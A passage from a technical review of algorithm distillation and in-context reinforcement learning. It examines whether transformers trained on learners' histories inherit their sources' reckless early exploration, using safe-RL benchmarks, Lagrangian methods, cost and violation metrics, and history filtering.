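Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, offer a more direct method. They specify several candidate algorithms, search for histories on which the candidates would act differently, and fix that set of histories before testing the transformer on them. They search because ordinary runs may never reach histories where the candidates differ. The distance between two policies is the total variation distance between their action probabilities, averaged over the chosen histories, and it runs from 0 to 1. If every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart, the model is within $\epsilon$ of one of them, and $\Delta > 2\epsilon$, then that candidate is the unique closest match. For example,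 if a stage-matching policy and an evidence-using policy are 0.5 apart and the model is within 0.2 of the first, it must be at least 0.3 from the second.

Wu and colleagues caution that the method finds the nearest candidate on a list and does not identify a unique internal algorithm. For predicting whether a model will hit something, its behaviour on the right histories matters more than its internal algorithm. For AD, useful histories would include careful episodes from another room and long unrewarded runs in which the agent has already located several obstacles. Whether a model replays a schedule or responds to what it has seen may vary between models. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* cites evidence that networks shift between memorising, identifying the system they are in and learning from context, depending on their training data.

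### Language models and exploration traces

Researchers can also test this question in large language models, because they can put past attempts and their rewards into the prompt as text and edit them. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models that had no special training for in-context reinforcement learning. The models made repeated attempts at programming problems, and Qwen-3.5-9B also attempted ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks.

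Qwen did better with its past attempts in the prompt than without them. It did almost as well when the rewards were random or missing, and it stayed well above the no-history baseline even when they were inverted so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. In a second test, all six models saw the same past attempts with different rewards attached. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 147 did better with history than without it, but the true rewards beat both the random and the inverted ones in only 14 of those. Ties counted against the true rewards, so the test may understate their usefulness on problems that a model solved under every condition.

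When Qwen's prompt included ten past programs without their rewards, the share of its new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. The worst of the ten reappeared in 3.1 per cent of outputs, up from 0.7 per cent without a history. Including its true low reward reduced that only to 2.5 per cent, and an explicit instruction to try something different made little further difference. In a hazardous task, this kind of repetition would make another blunder more likely after the first.

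Those results don't apply directly to AD. In AD's training data, the learners' later actions depend on earlier rewards, so the loss penalises a model for ignoring those rewards. Kwon and colleagues also explicitly exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their claims.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, applied the AD objective to a language model. They recorded UCB choosing among 5 or 20 options described in words, such as items of clothing, and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time, to predict UCB's next choice from the history. They compared many models and methods in pairs and counted how often each earned significantly more reward than the other. Training raised Flash's win rate from 27.7 to 65.6 per cent, above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro at its best (60.0) but well below UCB itself (90.6). Putting five UCB records in the prompt as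 examples, without any training, left Flash at 27.5.

The training also transferred to harder problems. Flash trained on easy problems with 5 options won 48.4 per cent of comparisons on hard problems with 20, against 34.0 per cent for an untrained version that received a summary of its history. It had evidently learned something about exploring that did not depend on particular options. In a test with film recommendations, the trained model reached 89.3 per cent, close to LinUCB's 96.4, but its prompt included LinUCB's running estimate and exploration bonus for every film. The model only had to add the two numbers for each film and pick the largest total. With the raw history alone, the trained model reached 28.6 per cent.

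None of these studies measured harm. Nie and colleagues report reward, lost reward and how often a model picks each option, and Kwon and colleagues report task scores. The "costs" in Wu and colleagues are prices for using a tool, which reduce the final reward. A model that explores well by these measures could still be dangerous. UCB adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. The bonus is unlimited for an untried option, so if one of twenty options were hazardous, a perfect copy of UCB would choose it within the first twenty rounds.

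## Does a safer source produce a safer model?

If a distilled model inherits the early behaviour of its source, an obvious remedy is to use a better-behaved source. One research group, based mainly at the University of Virginia, has tried two sources in environments that record cost as well as reward. Moeini and colleagues distilled a standard safe learner, which receives an adjustable penalty for harm. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a hand-written teacher that explores less when it has less of its cost budget left. Models distilled from the safe learner failed in most of the environments. Those distilled from the teacher were generally much more capable, but they still exceeded their budgets in 12 to 36 per cent of episodes, depending on the environment.

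### Five environments with hidden hazards

The simplest environment is SafeDarkRoom, the grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a simulated robot drives around an arena. It senses its own position and motion but has no working range sensor, so it detects a goal or a hazard only by reaching it. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated legged robot earns reward by running and incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit it can't observe.

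In the grid and the two navigation tasks, Moeini and colleagues placed goals and obstacles differently in training and at test. They argue that goals scattered at random make the test too easy, because a model can reach a new goal by interpolating between the goals it met in training. The agent starts at the centre of the map. They therefore concentrated goals and obstacles near the centre for training and near the edge for testing. For a square at distance $d$ from the centre, the chance of an obstacle follows

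$$P_{\text{train}} \propto e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad P_{\text{test}} \propto e^{\alpha d}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

If 25 obstacles are drawn one at a time with these weights on a nine-by-nine grid, any given square next to the start holds an obstacle in about two-thirds of training rooms but only about a tenth of test rooms. An agent that moved exactly like its source would therefore incur less cost in its first few steps at test than the source did in training, and more once it approached the edge, so low early cost at test doesn't prove that a model has become careful.

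HalfCheetah and Ant have no such shift. Their test speed limits are new to the model, but they come from the same range as the training limits.

### What an average can hide

Moeini and colleagues apply the budget to every episode separately. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same group (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), applies it only to the average over all test episodes, a weaker constraint that can hide a harmful start. The follow-up also adds a check on each action while the agent is running. In the two navigation tasks, the checked agent at first incurred more cost than the unchecked one. After its cost fell below the unchecked agent's, it was about 25 per cent lower in PointGoal and 20 per cent lower in CarGoal. Those figures leave out the first episodes, when the checked agent's cost was higher, so they too can hide a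 harmful start. In a separate comparison that covered a range of budgets and averaged over all episodes, the reductions were only about 2 and 1 per cent.

Mean cost is also misleading when budgets differ between deployments. Suppose one user allows a cost of 1 and another allows 15, and the agent incurs 5 for each of them. The mean cost of 5 is well below the mean budget of 8, but the first user's agent has overspent by 4. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues report the violation rate and the excess cost in their distillation study as well. For an episode cost $G_c$ and a budget $\delta$, the two measures are related by

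$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, G_c-\delta)\right] = \Pr(G_c>\delta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[G_c-\delta \mid G_c>\delta\right].$$

The left side is the excess cost, and the first factor on the right is the violation rate. Dividing the excess cost by the violation rate gives the average overshoot, which is how far a violating episode exceeds its budget on average. Two agents can have the same excess cost even if one has many small overruns and the other has a few large ones.

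Both measures still average over a whole deployment. An agent that exceeds its budget only in the first of 50 episodes has a violation rate of 2 per cent. A reader can tell whether the start was safe only from a curve that plots each episode.

### A learner that pays for harm

The safe learner that Moeini and colleagues distilled is PPO-Lagrangian. It combines PPO, the standard method that changes a policy in small steps, with an adjustable price on cost. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power systems, gives the general formula. With a single cost it reads

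$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-b\right),$$

where $J_r$ is the policy's expected return, $J_c$ is its expected cost, $b$ is the cost limit and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. PPO changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$. Meanwhile, the learner adjusts the price according to the costs it has observed:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\right).$$

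The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises when cost is above the budget. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Because the penalty is learned, the designer doesn't have to guess the right value before training.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety penalty, rises only after the harm has happened. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the cost limit is zero and early episodes each have a cost of 5. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of safe-learning tasks, uses a step size of 0.035 for several Lagrangian learners. At that step size, each update adds 0.175 to the multiplier. A route that crosses one obstacle to reach a goal worth 1 still yields a net gain until the multiplier passes 1, which takes six updates. In the first episode, the multiplier makes no difference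 because the policy is still close to random.

PPO-Lagrangian is therefore safe mainly in that it should end up within its limit. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) shows the typical course of training with a similar learner. Early in training, the controller followed power demand closely and violated its temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it began to stay within the limits and followed demand where it could.

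Even later in training, compliance can be unsteady. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to a Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the safety penalty) that oscillates and overshoots. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from visual input, found that PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to its safety limits but often earned the lowest reward of the methods tested. Fluctuations in the multiplier prevented it from complying consistently.

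Ray and colleagues recommend judging safe learners by their average cost over all of training as well as by the cost of the final policy. This matters even more for a source algorithm, because the transformer imitates the entire run.

For the grid, Moeini and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, and recorded 50,000 steps of learning for each limit. In the other four environments, they used a limit of 0 and collected between 2 and 5 million steps. The usual limit in *Safety-Gymnasium* is 25. They wanted varied experience of cost, so they kept histories that run from high-cost exploration to near-zero cost.

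If the cost limit $b$ is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease, because cost in these tasks is never negative and so $J_c - b$ can't fall below zero. If the learner keeps making mistakes, the multiplier keeps rising, and eventually the best policy may be to avoid anything that could incur a cost, including running or searching.

### Some of the models failed by doing too little

In the grid, Safe AD learned from these histories. Its return rose and its cost fell over the test episodes, though more slowly and less far than with SCARED, the group's own method, which optimises return and cost directly. In the navigation tasks, return improved but cost didn't fall. In Ant, cost rose over the episodes while return declined.

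PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell to near zero by the end of its histories, so a model that copied them faithfully would eventually have improved too. In navigation and in Ant, the models didn't reproduce this improvement, which was supposed to justify the bad start. Inheriting the bad start therefore doesn't explain these failures.

The test may have been too short for some of that improvement to appear. If a single run in the grid lasted 50,000 steps, it contained more than 1,600 episodes of up to 30 moves each, while the test lasted 50 episodes. Moeini and colleagues thinned out the histories to fit the model's limited context, which should make the copy improve faster, but perhaps not fast enough to show the full improvement in 50 episodes. Slow improvement can't explain the rising cost in Ant, though.

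The amount of data also mattered. When Moeini and colleagues kept only 5 per cent of the grid data, the model acted randomly in the test rooms. Kwon and colleagues add that the original Safe AD models had trained on only eight tasks per environment.

Kwon and colleagues re-examined the same models, using the per-episode averages from the original evaluation for the grid, HalfCheetah and Ant, and testing the navigation models again over 20 episodes. In HalfCheetah, the model never incurred any cost, but its return was negative in every episode. The standard version of the task rewards forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort, so a negative return means the robot made little or no forward progress. In CarGoal, the model reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes, at a far lower cost than the later teacher-trained model. Judged by cost alone, the HalfCheetah model would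 look perfectly safe, as would the agent that spends all its moves on the centre square of the dark room.

The limit of zero may have caused the inactivity in HalfCheetah, if the source itself learned to move less. The training loss is another possible cause. For continuous actions, such as how hard to push each joint, Moeini and colleagues minimised the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, which is smallest when the model predicts the average action. An untrained source pushes its joints randomly in both directions, so its average push is close to zero, and a model that learns this average could stand still where its source moved. The equality between source and model doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the model reproduces the full range of the source's actions and not just their average. Neither paper tests these two explanations, which could both be true.

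### A teacher that watches its budget

The teacher in Kwon and colleagues' study follows fixed rules, but it remembers earlier episodes, so its behaviour improves as a learner's would. It isn't given the speed limit or the locations of the goal and hazards. It acts only on states, rewards, costs and the ends of episodes, all of which the distilled model will also observe. Kwon and colleagues checked this in the grid by rerunning the teacher on the recorded observations alone, and it reproduced every history. The model therefore never has to imitate a decision that depends on hidden information, as it might if the source were a group of parallel learners that pool their discoveries.

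Each history has one budget, which starts afresh in every episode. The teacher behaves in two phases:

$$\pi_T = \begin{cases}\text{Search}, & \text{until the first reward (goal tasks) or the first cost (velocity tasks)},\\ \text{Expert}, & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

While searching the grid, the teacher tries a new move with probability $0.1 + 0.9\,B/15$, where $B$ is the remaining budget out of a maximum of 15, and otherwise waits. The probability is 100 per cent with the full budget, 40 per cent with 5 left and 10 per cent with nothing left. The teacher never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has tried every move from its current square, it walks along the shortest known path to the nearest square with an untried one. The first reward reveals the goal and ends the search. From then on, the expert takes the shortest known path to the goal on which it has never observed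 a cost, and then stays there.

These rules slow exploration when the budget runs low, but they don't stop it. After two waits in a row, the teacher must try a move even if it has no budget left. Even at the lowest probability, it tries a new move about every 2.7 steps.

In the navigation tasks, the search drives the robot to the nearest unvisited point on a grid laid over the arena. While at least half of the budget remains, ground near an earlier cost carries only a light penalty, so the robot may cut across a known hazard. Below half, the penalty becomes prohibitive and the search skips points close to known hazards. With no budget left, the robot moves off any ground where it has incurred a cost and then stands still. As before, the first reward starts the expert phase, in which the robot drives to the estimated position of the goal. A separate controller, trained with PPO to reach nearby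 points, steers the robot.

In the velocity tasks, the teacher can't see the speed limit and can find it only by exceeding it. Suppose the limit in HalfCheetah is 3.2 metres per second and the robot starts at 1. Every 25 steps, the teacher raises the speed by about 0.5, as long as the budget covers another attempt. At 3.5 the robot incurs its first cost, so the teacher stops searching and returns to 3, the last speed that incurred no cost. If enough budget remains at the start of a later episode, the teacher tries 3.25 for 25 steps to locate the limit more precisely.

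Every velocity history that reaches the expert phase therefore contains at least one cost. The search sometimes never ends, for example because the budget is below 2 and doesn't cover even the first attempt. Training a model on these histories means training it to imitate behaviour that includes exceeding the limit once.

The expert incurs the later costs in these histories deliberately. Running faster earns more reward, so it runs at the slowest speed known to incur a cost for as long as the budget covers it. It aims to keep cost within the budget, not to minimise it, which the constrained problem allows.

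### More capable models that still overspend

Kwon and colleagues trained Safe AD on histories from this teacher. Half of the histories used a strong expert and half used a weaker one, and this mixture also affects the results. The table gives the model's results on test tasks, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how often the teacher exceeded its budget in the training histories, first with the strong expert and then with the weaker one.

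| Environment | Budget range | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Teacher's violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1–15 | 0.894 | 3.85 | 22.9% | 0.60 | 5.0%, 5.3% |
| PointGoal | 10–50 | 0.173 | 10.04 | 13.9% | 4.20 | 11.5%, 25.8% |
| CarGoal | 10–50 | 0.489 | 14.77 | 20.7% | 5.84 | 12.7%, 33.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0–15 | 206.7 | 3.70 | 12.3% | 2.46 | 12.3%, 25.6% |
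| Ant | 0–15 | 350.9 | 5.55 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 7.3%, 12.5% |

The final return is the mean over the last three episodes. The other measures cover the whole deployment, which lasted 50 episodes in the grid, 20 in navigation and 10 in the velocity tasks. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal. The grid is a larger version with 13 by 13 squares and 50 obstacles. Its returns can exceed 1, so 0.894 is not a success rate.

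Mean cost is below the middle of the budget range in every environment, which makes the models look safer than they were. In HalfCheetah, about one episode in eight exceeded its budget, but the average overrun was 20, and two thirds of the robot's total cost was above the budget. In Ant, more than one episode in three exceeded the budget, with an average overrun of about 6. Averaged over all episodes, the excess cost is similar in the two environments, although an operator might regard frequent small overruns and rare large ones as different problems.

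In the velocity tasks, cost was still highest in the first episode and dropped sharply afterwards. In HalfCheetah, the return fell at the same time, which would be expected if the robot had been running above the speed limit and then slowed down. The model may have used the first costs in its context to locate the limit, but a model that had merely learned to always slow down in the second episode would produce the same curve.

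In Ant, the violation rate fell in the second episode but rose again over the rest of the deployment. In the grid and navigation tasks, cost declined and return rose over the episodes, so the early episodes were the worst on both measures.

The curves are more useful than the table for judging how a model behaves at the start. In the velocity tasks, a model that broke its budget in every first episode and never afterwards would have a violation rate of 10 per cent, which is lower than any in the table.

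Compared with the earlier models trained on PPO-Lagrangian histories, the teacher-trained models were generally more capable but not always less costly:

- In the grid, the return was higher in every episode, and the cost was lower until the last few episodes.
- In PointGoal, the return was about the same and the final cost slightly higher.
- In CarGoal, the success rate rose from about 5 to 49 per cent, at a much higher cost.
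- In HalfCheetah, the return went from negative to 206.7, while the mean cost went from zero to 3.70.
- In Ant, the return went from negative to 350.9.

Part of this added cost comes from doing the task at all, since a robot that never runs can't break a speed limit. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the source. The earlier models trained on eight tasks per environment, and the later ones on 64 to 309. The training settings, test tasks, and requested returns and costs also differed between the studies. Kwon and colleagues state that the differences in results cannot be attributed to the source of the histories.

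### The missing run of the teacher

The best evidence on whether a model inherits its source's safety would come from comparing the two on the same tasks. Kwon and colleagues didn't run the source on the test tasks under the model's conditions, so only its training record is available. In the grid, the model exceeded its budget more than four times as often as the source had in training. But the test rooms place goals and obstacles near the edge, so the source might also have struggled in them.

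Ant allows a fairer comparison because its test speed limits and budgets come from the same ranges as in training. The teacher's mean cost was about 2.8 per episode, and the model's was 5.55. The model's violation rate was roughly three to five times the teacher's. Harder tasks are unlikely to explain this gap, so the model probably lost some of the teacher's caution through imperfect imitation or through the return targets it received. HalfCheetah doesn't fit this pattern. The model's violation rate there matched the teacher's with the strong expert and was less than half the teacher's with the weak one.

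Kwon and colleagues also did not train a model on a teacher that ignores its budget, which would have shown whether the caution in the histories affects the model at all. Suppose a model trained on the cautious teacher incurs a cost of 8 in its first episode in the test rooms. If the cautious teacher also incurs 8 there, the model has copied it well, and the remaining harm comes from the teacher's way of searching or from the rooms themselves. If the teacher incurs only 3, the imitation has failed. If a model trained on the teacher that ignores its budget incurs 12, some of the caution has passed to the first model. Without these runs, a cost of 8 is compatible with all of these explanations.

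The teacher's result on the test tasks would also matter in practice, because the teacher needs no information that the model lacks and could control the agent on a new task by itself. If its cost were lower than the model's and its return similar, distilling it would have made the agent less safe. Such a teacher is difficult to write. Kwon and colleagues had to design the search rules, the expert and the switching event for each type of environment, which requires knowing in advance what kind of hazard the agent will meet.

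## Does filtering or shortening the histories remove the reckless start?

A careful teacher is hard to write, because its designer must know in advance what kind of hazard the agent will meet. Editing the histories of an ordinary learner is easier. Engineers can skip episodes, cut off the start of each run, keep only the best runs, or create artificial runs from an expert. Each edit changes which actions the model imitates, and some can make the reckless phase much shorter. But an edited history contains no information about where the hazards are in a new task, so if hazards move from task to task, the first episode can stay as dangerous as before.

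### Keeping every tenth episode

Take the source from the earlier example, which has an even chance of hitting a hazard in its first episode and a slightly lower chance in each later one, for a total of about 50 hits in 1,000 episodes. Suppose the engineers keep only episodes 1, 11, 21 and so on. A model that kept pace with these shortened runs would have an expected total of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{99} 0.5\times 0.99^{10j} = 0.5\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99^{10}}\approx 5.2$$

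hits. The table also shows what happens if they keep only every hundredth episode.

| Episodes kept | Length of the run | Expected hits in the run | Expected hits in the first ten episodes | Chance of a hit in the first episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Every tenth | 100 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Every hundredth | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Skipping episodes removes most of the harm from a long deployment but none from the first episode. Starting the selection at episode 10 instead of episode 1 lowers the first figure only to 0.46.

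A real model may not improve as quickly as the shortened histories do. The source has ten episodes of experience when it starts its eleventh, while the model reaches the same point after one. If the source hit an obstacle in its fourth episode and walks around it in its eleventh, the shortened history includes the detour but not the collision. In a new room, the model has no basis for walking around an obstacle it hasn't encountered.

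How much skipping episodes helps depends on why the source learned slowly. If the source needed ten episodes of small updates to act on one collision, skipping removes a delay the model doesn't need. But if it spent those episodes finding new obstacles, the model has to find them too. A random walk in the dark room enters about ten of the 81 squares in an episode, so no amount of skipping can produce a model that has information about the whole room after one episode.

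Skipping episodes also makes improvement easier to detect. The source's chance of a hit falls by only about 4 per cent across a context of four consecutive episodes, but by a third if the four are taken from every tenth episode.

Laskin and colleagues tested one rate of skipping, in the Key-to-Door experiment that shortened each 2,000-episode run to 200. The model learned much faster than its source, and because the source was a single A3C agent, pooled discoveries from parallel actors can't explain the difference. But they didn't compare the model with one trained on the full runs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of skipping. Key-to-Door also has no hazards. Moeini and colleagues measured cost and thinned their histories to fit the context. They varied the context length, network size and amount of data, but not the degree of thinning.

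### Cutting off the start

The most direct edit is to delete the reckless episodes. Suppose each task has a hazard on the left or right with equal odds, and late in its run the source still picks the hazardous side 5 per cent of the time. If the engineers delete all the earlier episodes, the remaining records have an error rate of 5 per cent.

The model nevertheless begins a new task with an empty context. In the training data, an empty context usually came before a step to the right in tasks with the hazard on the left, and before a step to the left in the others. The best prediction averages over both:

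$$P(\text{left}) = 0.5\times 0.05 + 0.5\times 0.95 = 0.5 .$$

The source learned which side was safe from its early collisions. The engineers deleted those collisions from the histories, so the model picks the wrong side half the time.

The result is different when tasks have more in common. Let $\rho$ be the share of tasks with the hazard on the left and $e$ the late source's error rate. With an empty context, the model acts like a late source from a randomly drawn training task. That task and the new one have their hazards on opposite sides with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$, so the model's error rate in its first episode is

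$$e + (1-2e)\cdot 2\rho(1-\rho).$$

If the hazard is always on the left, this equals $e$, and the model errs only 5 per cent of the time from its first episode. Cutting off the start would work for such hazards, for example a pit that is in the same corner of every room. If the hazard is on the left in nine tasks out of ten, the model errs 21 per cent of the time, while an agent that always went right would err only 10 per cent.

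If the record includes costs, the first episode reveals which side is safe. The remaining histories still contain a few mistakes followed by a step to the other side, so the model could learn to match the source's 5 per cent from its second episode on. Cutting the histories would then have reduced a long reckless phase to a single episode.

If the record leaves out costs and the rewards are the same on both sides, the first mistake tends to persist. In the training data, when a late source went left, left was the safe side 95 per cent of the time. A model that has gone left by chance therefore treats its own move as evidence that left is safe. It goes left again with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 90 per cent, even if it has just walked into the hazard. *Shaking the foundations* analyses this kind of mistake.

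In larger tasks, a deep cut also removes the examples of searching. Expert distillation, the extreme case, mostly failed for this reason. A shallower cut may keep enough failed attempts to learn from, which would explain why AD could still do well when Tarasov and colleagues trained it on the last third of each history.

### Selecting whole histories by return

Instead of editing each run, engineers can choose between runs. Chen and colleagues call their version learning history filtering. It gives each history a score based on the returns of its episodes. Write $\bar R$ for the mean return in the history, $R_G$ for the gap between its highest and lowest returns, and $R_{\max}$ for the highest return available on the task. Let $\bar R_D$ be the average drop in return, counting only the episodes that earned less than the one before and writing each drop as a negative number. Then

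$$\text{Improvement} = \frac{\bar R + R_G}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = 1 + \frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}},$$

and the overall score is $U = \text{Improvement} + \lambda\cdot\text{Stability}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on stability. The probability of keeping a history is

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{U - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}},$$

with the minimum and maximum taken over all histories of the same task. The program goes through the histories repeatedly, adding each one with this probability, until the filtered set is as large as the original. The worst history on each task never gets in and the best one gets in on every pass, so the filtered set contains duplicates. With three histories scoring 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, and about two thirds of a large filtered set would be copies of the best history.

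The experiments used 100 runs of PPO on each training task. In a nine-by-nine dark room, each run lasted 1,000 steps, or about 50 episodes. Training used 73 of the room's goals, and testing used the other 8. Chen and colleagues also used three other grid tasks and eight simulated robot-arm tasks. They applied the filter to AD and to the planning method of Son and colleagues. On the grid tasks, they also applied it to decision-pretrained transformers (DPT), which require the optimal actions to be known. The table shows how much filtering raised the mean return over all test episodes, averaged over tasks.

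| Training data | AD | Planning method | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grid tasks | 8.8% | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Grid tasks, 30% of the agents random | 27.8% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Grid tasks, first half of each run only | 11.2% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Grid tasks, smaller network | 12.6% | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| Eight robot-arm tasks | 11.7% | 46.2% | – |
| Four robot-arm tasks, SAC as the source | 44.0% | 9.2% | – |

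Filtering gives fairly consistent gains, but some of the averages depend heavily on one task. With random agents in the data, filtering raised AD's return by 90.7 per cent in the ordinary dark room and by 1.2 to 13.8 per cent in the other three grid tasks. In the ordinary dark room, the filter worked best with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2. Scoring by improvement alone, or almost entirely by stability, gave worse results that were still comparable to no filtering. The half-run experiment removed the skilled half of each history and kept the reckless half, so it doesn't test cutting off the start.

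An average over all test episodes can rise without any change in the first one, and there is a reason to expect this. A model trained perfectly on filtered data would choose its first action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{p(a)\,P(\text{kept}\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,P(\text{kept}\mid b)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the source's probability of opening with $a$, and $P(\text{kept}\mid a)$ is the share of histories opening with $a$ that survive the filter, averaged over tasks. The filter can change the opening move only if some openings lead to better runs across the whole family of tasks. In a dark room with goals on every side, a first step to the left is as good as a first step to the right, so filtering leaves the balance between them unchanged.

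The experiment with random agents fits this account. An untrained PPO agent also acts almost at random, so removing the random agents hardly changes what the first episodes look like. The random histories probably harm performance later, because after a few unrewarded episodes, a model trained on them would be somewhat more likely to predict the actions of an agent that never improves. Filtering out most of these histories would weaken that tendency.

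### A higher score for a worse start

The improvement score can even count against a good start. Take two histories of five episodes on a task where the highest possible return is 1:

| Returns | Mean | Gap | Improvement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 |

If the task had only these two histories, the filter would always discard the one that started well. More generally, raising the return of the worst episode in a 50-episode run by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.002 but narrows the gap by 0.1, so the improvement score falls by 0.049.

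This is a reasonable choice for AD, since the model can only learn improvement from histories that contain it. It may rarely matter in the dark room, where almost every run includes an episode with no reward, so the gap mainly separates runs that find the goal from runs that never do. The mean then gives a higher score to runs that find it early, which may be why filtering helps. The preference for a bad start would matter more on tasks where runs begin at very different levels of performance.

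The score also doesn't include a cost for unsafe behaviour. Suppose a quick route to the goal crosses obstacles and earns a return of 1, while a longer, clear route earns 0.8 because the agent arrives later. A run that keeps crossing the obstacles, with returns of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, has an overall score of 1.8 when $\lambda$ is 1. A run that switches to the clear route, with returns of 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.8, scores 1.56, because the lower returns after the switch count as a loss of both skill and stability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods are inadequate for safety-critical uses and propose adding a cost function in future work.

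### What a filter on cost could change

Putting cost into the same formula would reproduce the problem, because a run whose cost fell from 10 to 0 would show more improvement than one whose cost fell from 2 to 0. A filter aimed at the reckless start has to be based directly on the first episodes, for example by keeping only the runs that had no collision in their first episode.

In the task with a hazard on the left or right, half of the runs would pass the filter. In each of them, the source learner had guessed the safe side on its first move. A model with an empty context can copy only the average of these guesses, so it still moves toward the hazard half the time.

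The filter would also have deleted every record of a collision in the first episode. Half of all deployments would still begin with a collision, but the training data would contain no example of a source learning from that mistake. Moeini and colleagues kept the high-cost early episodes in their data because they wanted the model to learn from varied experience of cost.

A cost filter could still make the model explore more slowly, because an agent can copy a slow pace without knowing the room's layout. Suppose half of the runs in the dark room start by entering two new squares and the other half by entering ten, and each new square has a 0.31 chance of holding an obstacle. The slow runs avoid every obstacle, and so pass the filter, 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the fast ones. Of the runs that pass, 95 per cent are slow. A model trained on them would enter about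 2.4 new squares in its first episode on average, down from 6, and would expect to discover about 0.7 new obstacles, down from 1.9. It would also take longer to find the goal. The gain depends on the data already containing some cautious runs, and training without a penalty for harm does not encourage ordinary learners to produce many.

### Artificial histories from a noisy expert

Zisman and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to produce histories without running a learner. Their method, noise distillation, mixes random actions into an optimal policy for a task. The noise decreases over the episodes, so the record resembles that of a learner gradually improving. In principle, this lets the designer control how reckless the recorded start is.

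The noise level doesn't affect how often the model errs in its own first episode. In the left-or-right task, an expert that knows the safe side and acts at random 40 per cent of the time errs in 20 per cent of its first episodes. A model with an empty context errs in half of them. Their error rates differ because the expert acts on knowledge that is missing from the record.

Moeini and colleagues compared noise distillation with ordinary Safe AD in their grid of hidden obstacles. The noise-based model failed to generalise to the test rooms, while ordinary Safe AD learned in them. They argue that noise varies the actions at random without producing structured exploration, so the histories contain no useful examples of avoiding obstacles. This is plausible, because a noisy expert that hits an obstacle learns nothing from it. It already has the obstacle's location, and it otherwise heads for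 a goal that the model can't observe. But the comparison covers only one environment, with a deliberate difference between training and test rooms, and it doesn't test the explanation separately.

Random actions alone may not be the problem. In the larger grid that Kwon and colleagues used, the weaker of their two experts was the strong one acting randomly 30 per cent of the time. Models trained only on histories with this noisy expert still learned the task, reaching a final return of 0.709, compared with 1.087 for those trained only on the strong expert. Their violation rates were almost equal, at 25.0 and 23.9 per cent respectively. The teacher in these histories, unlike the expert in noise distillation, had to find the goal first. This could explain why the result was better than in noise distillation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

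### Better demonstrations and more violations

Kwon and colleagues also ran the most informative experiment on selecting histories, in which they varied data quality and measured cost. They trained Safe AD on 16 histories per task, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent came from the teacher with the strong expert and the rest from the teacher with the weak one. The strong expert earned more, and the teacher that used it exceeded its budget less often, so selecting histories by return or by cost would tend to favour those from the teacher with the strong expert.

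The table gives the results on test tasks, averaged over three training runs. The last five columns show the violation rate for each share of strong-expert histories.

| Environment | Final return, 0% strong | Final return, 100% strong | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.709 | 1.087 | 25.0% | 21.1% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| PointGoal | 0.205 | 0.142 | 17.0% | 14.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
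| CarGoal | 0.280 | 0.377 | 25.7% | 15.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 166.4 | 462.5 | 17.3% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 29.8% |
| Ant | 188.7 | 419.2 | 27.2% | 30.6% | 33.1% | 15.4% | 48.0% |

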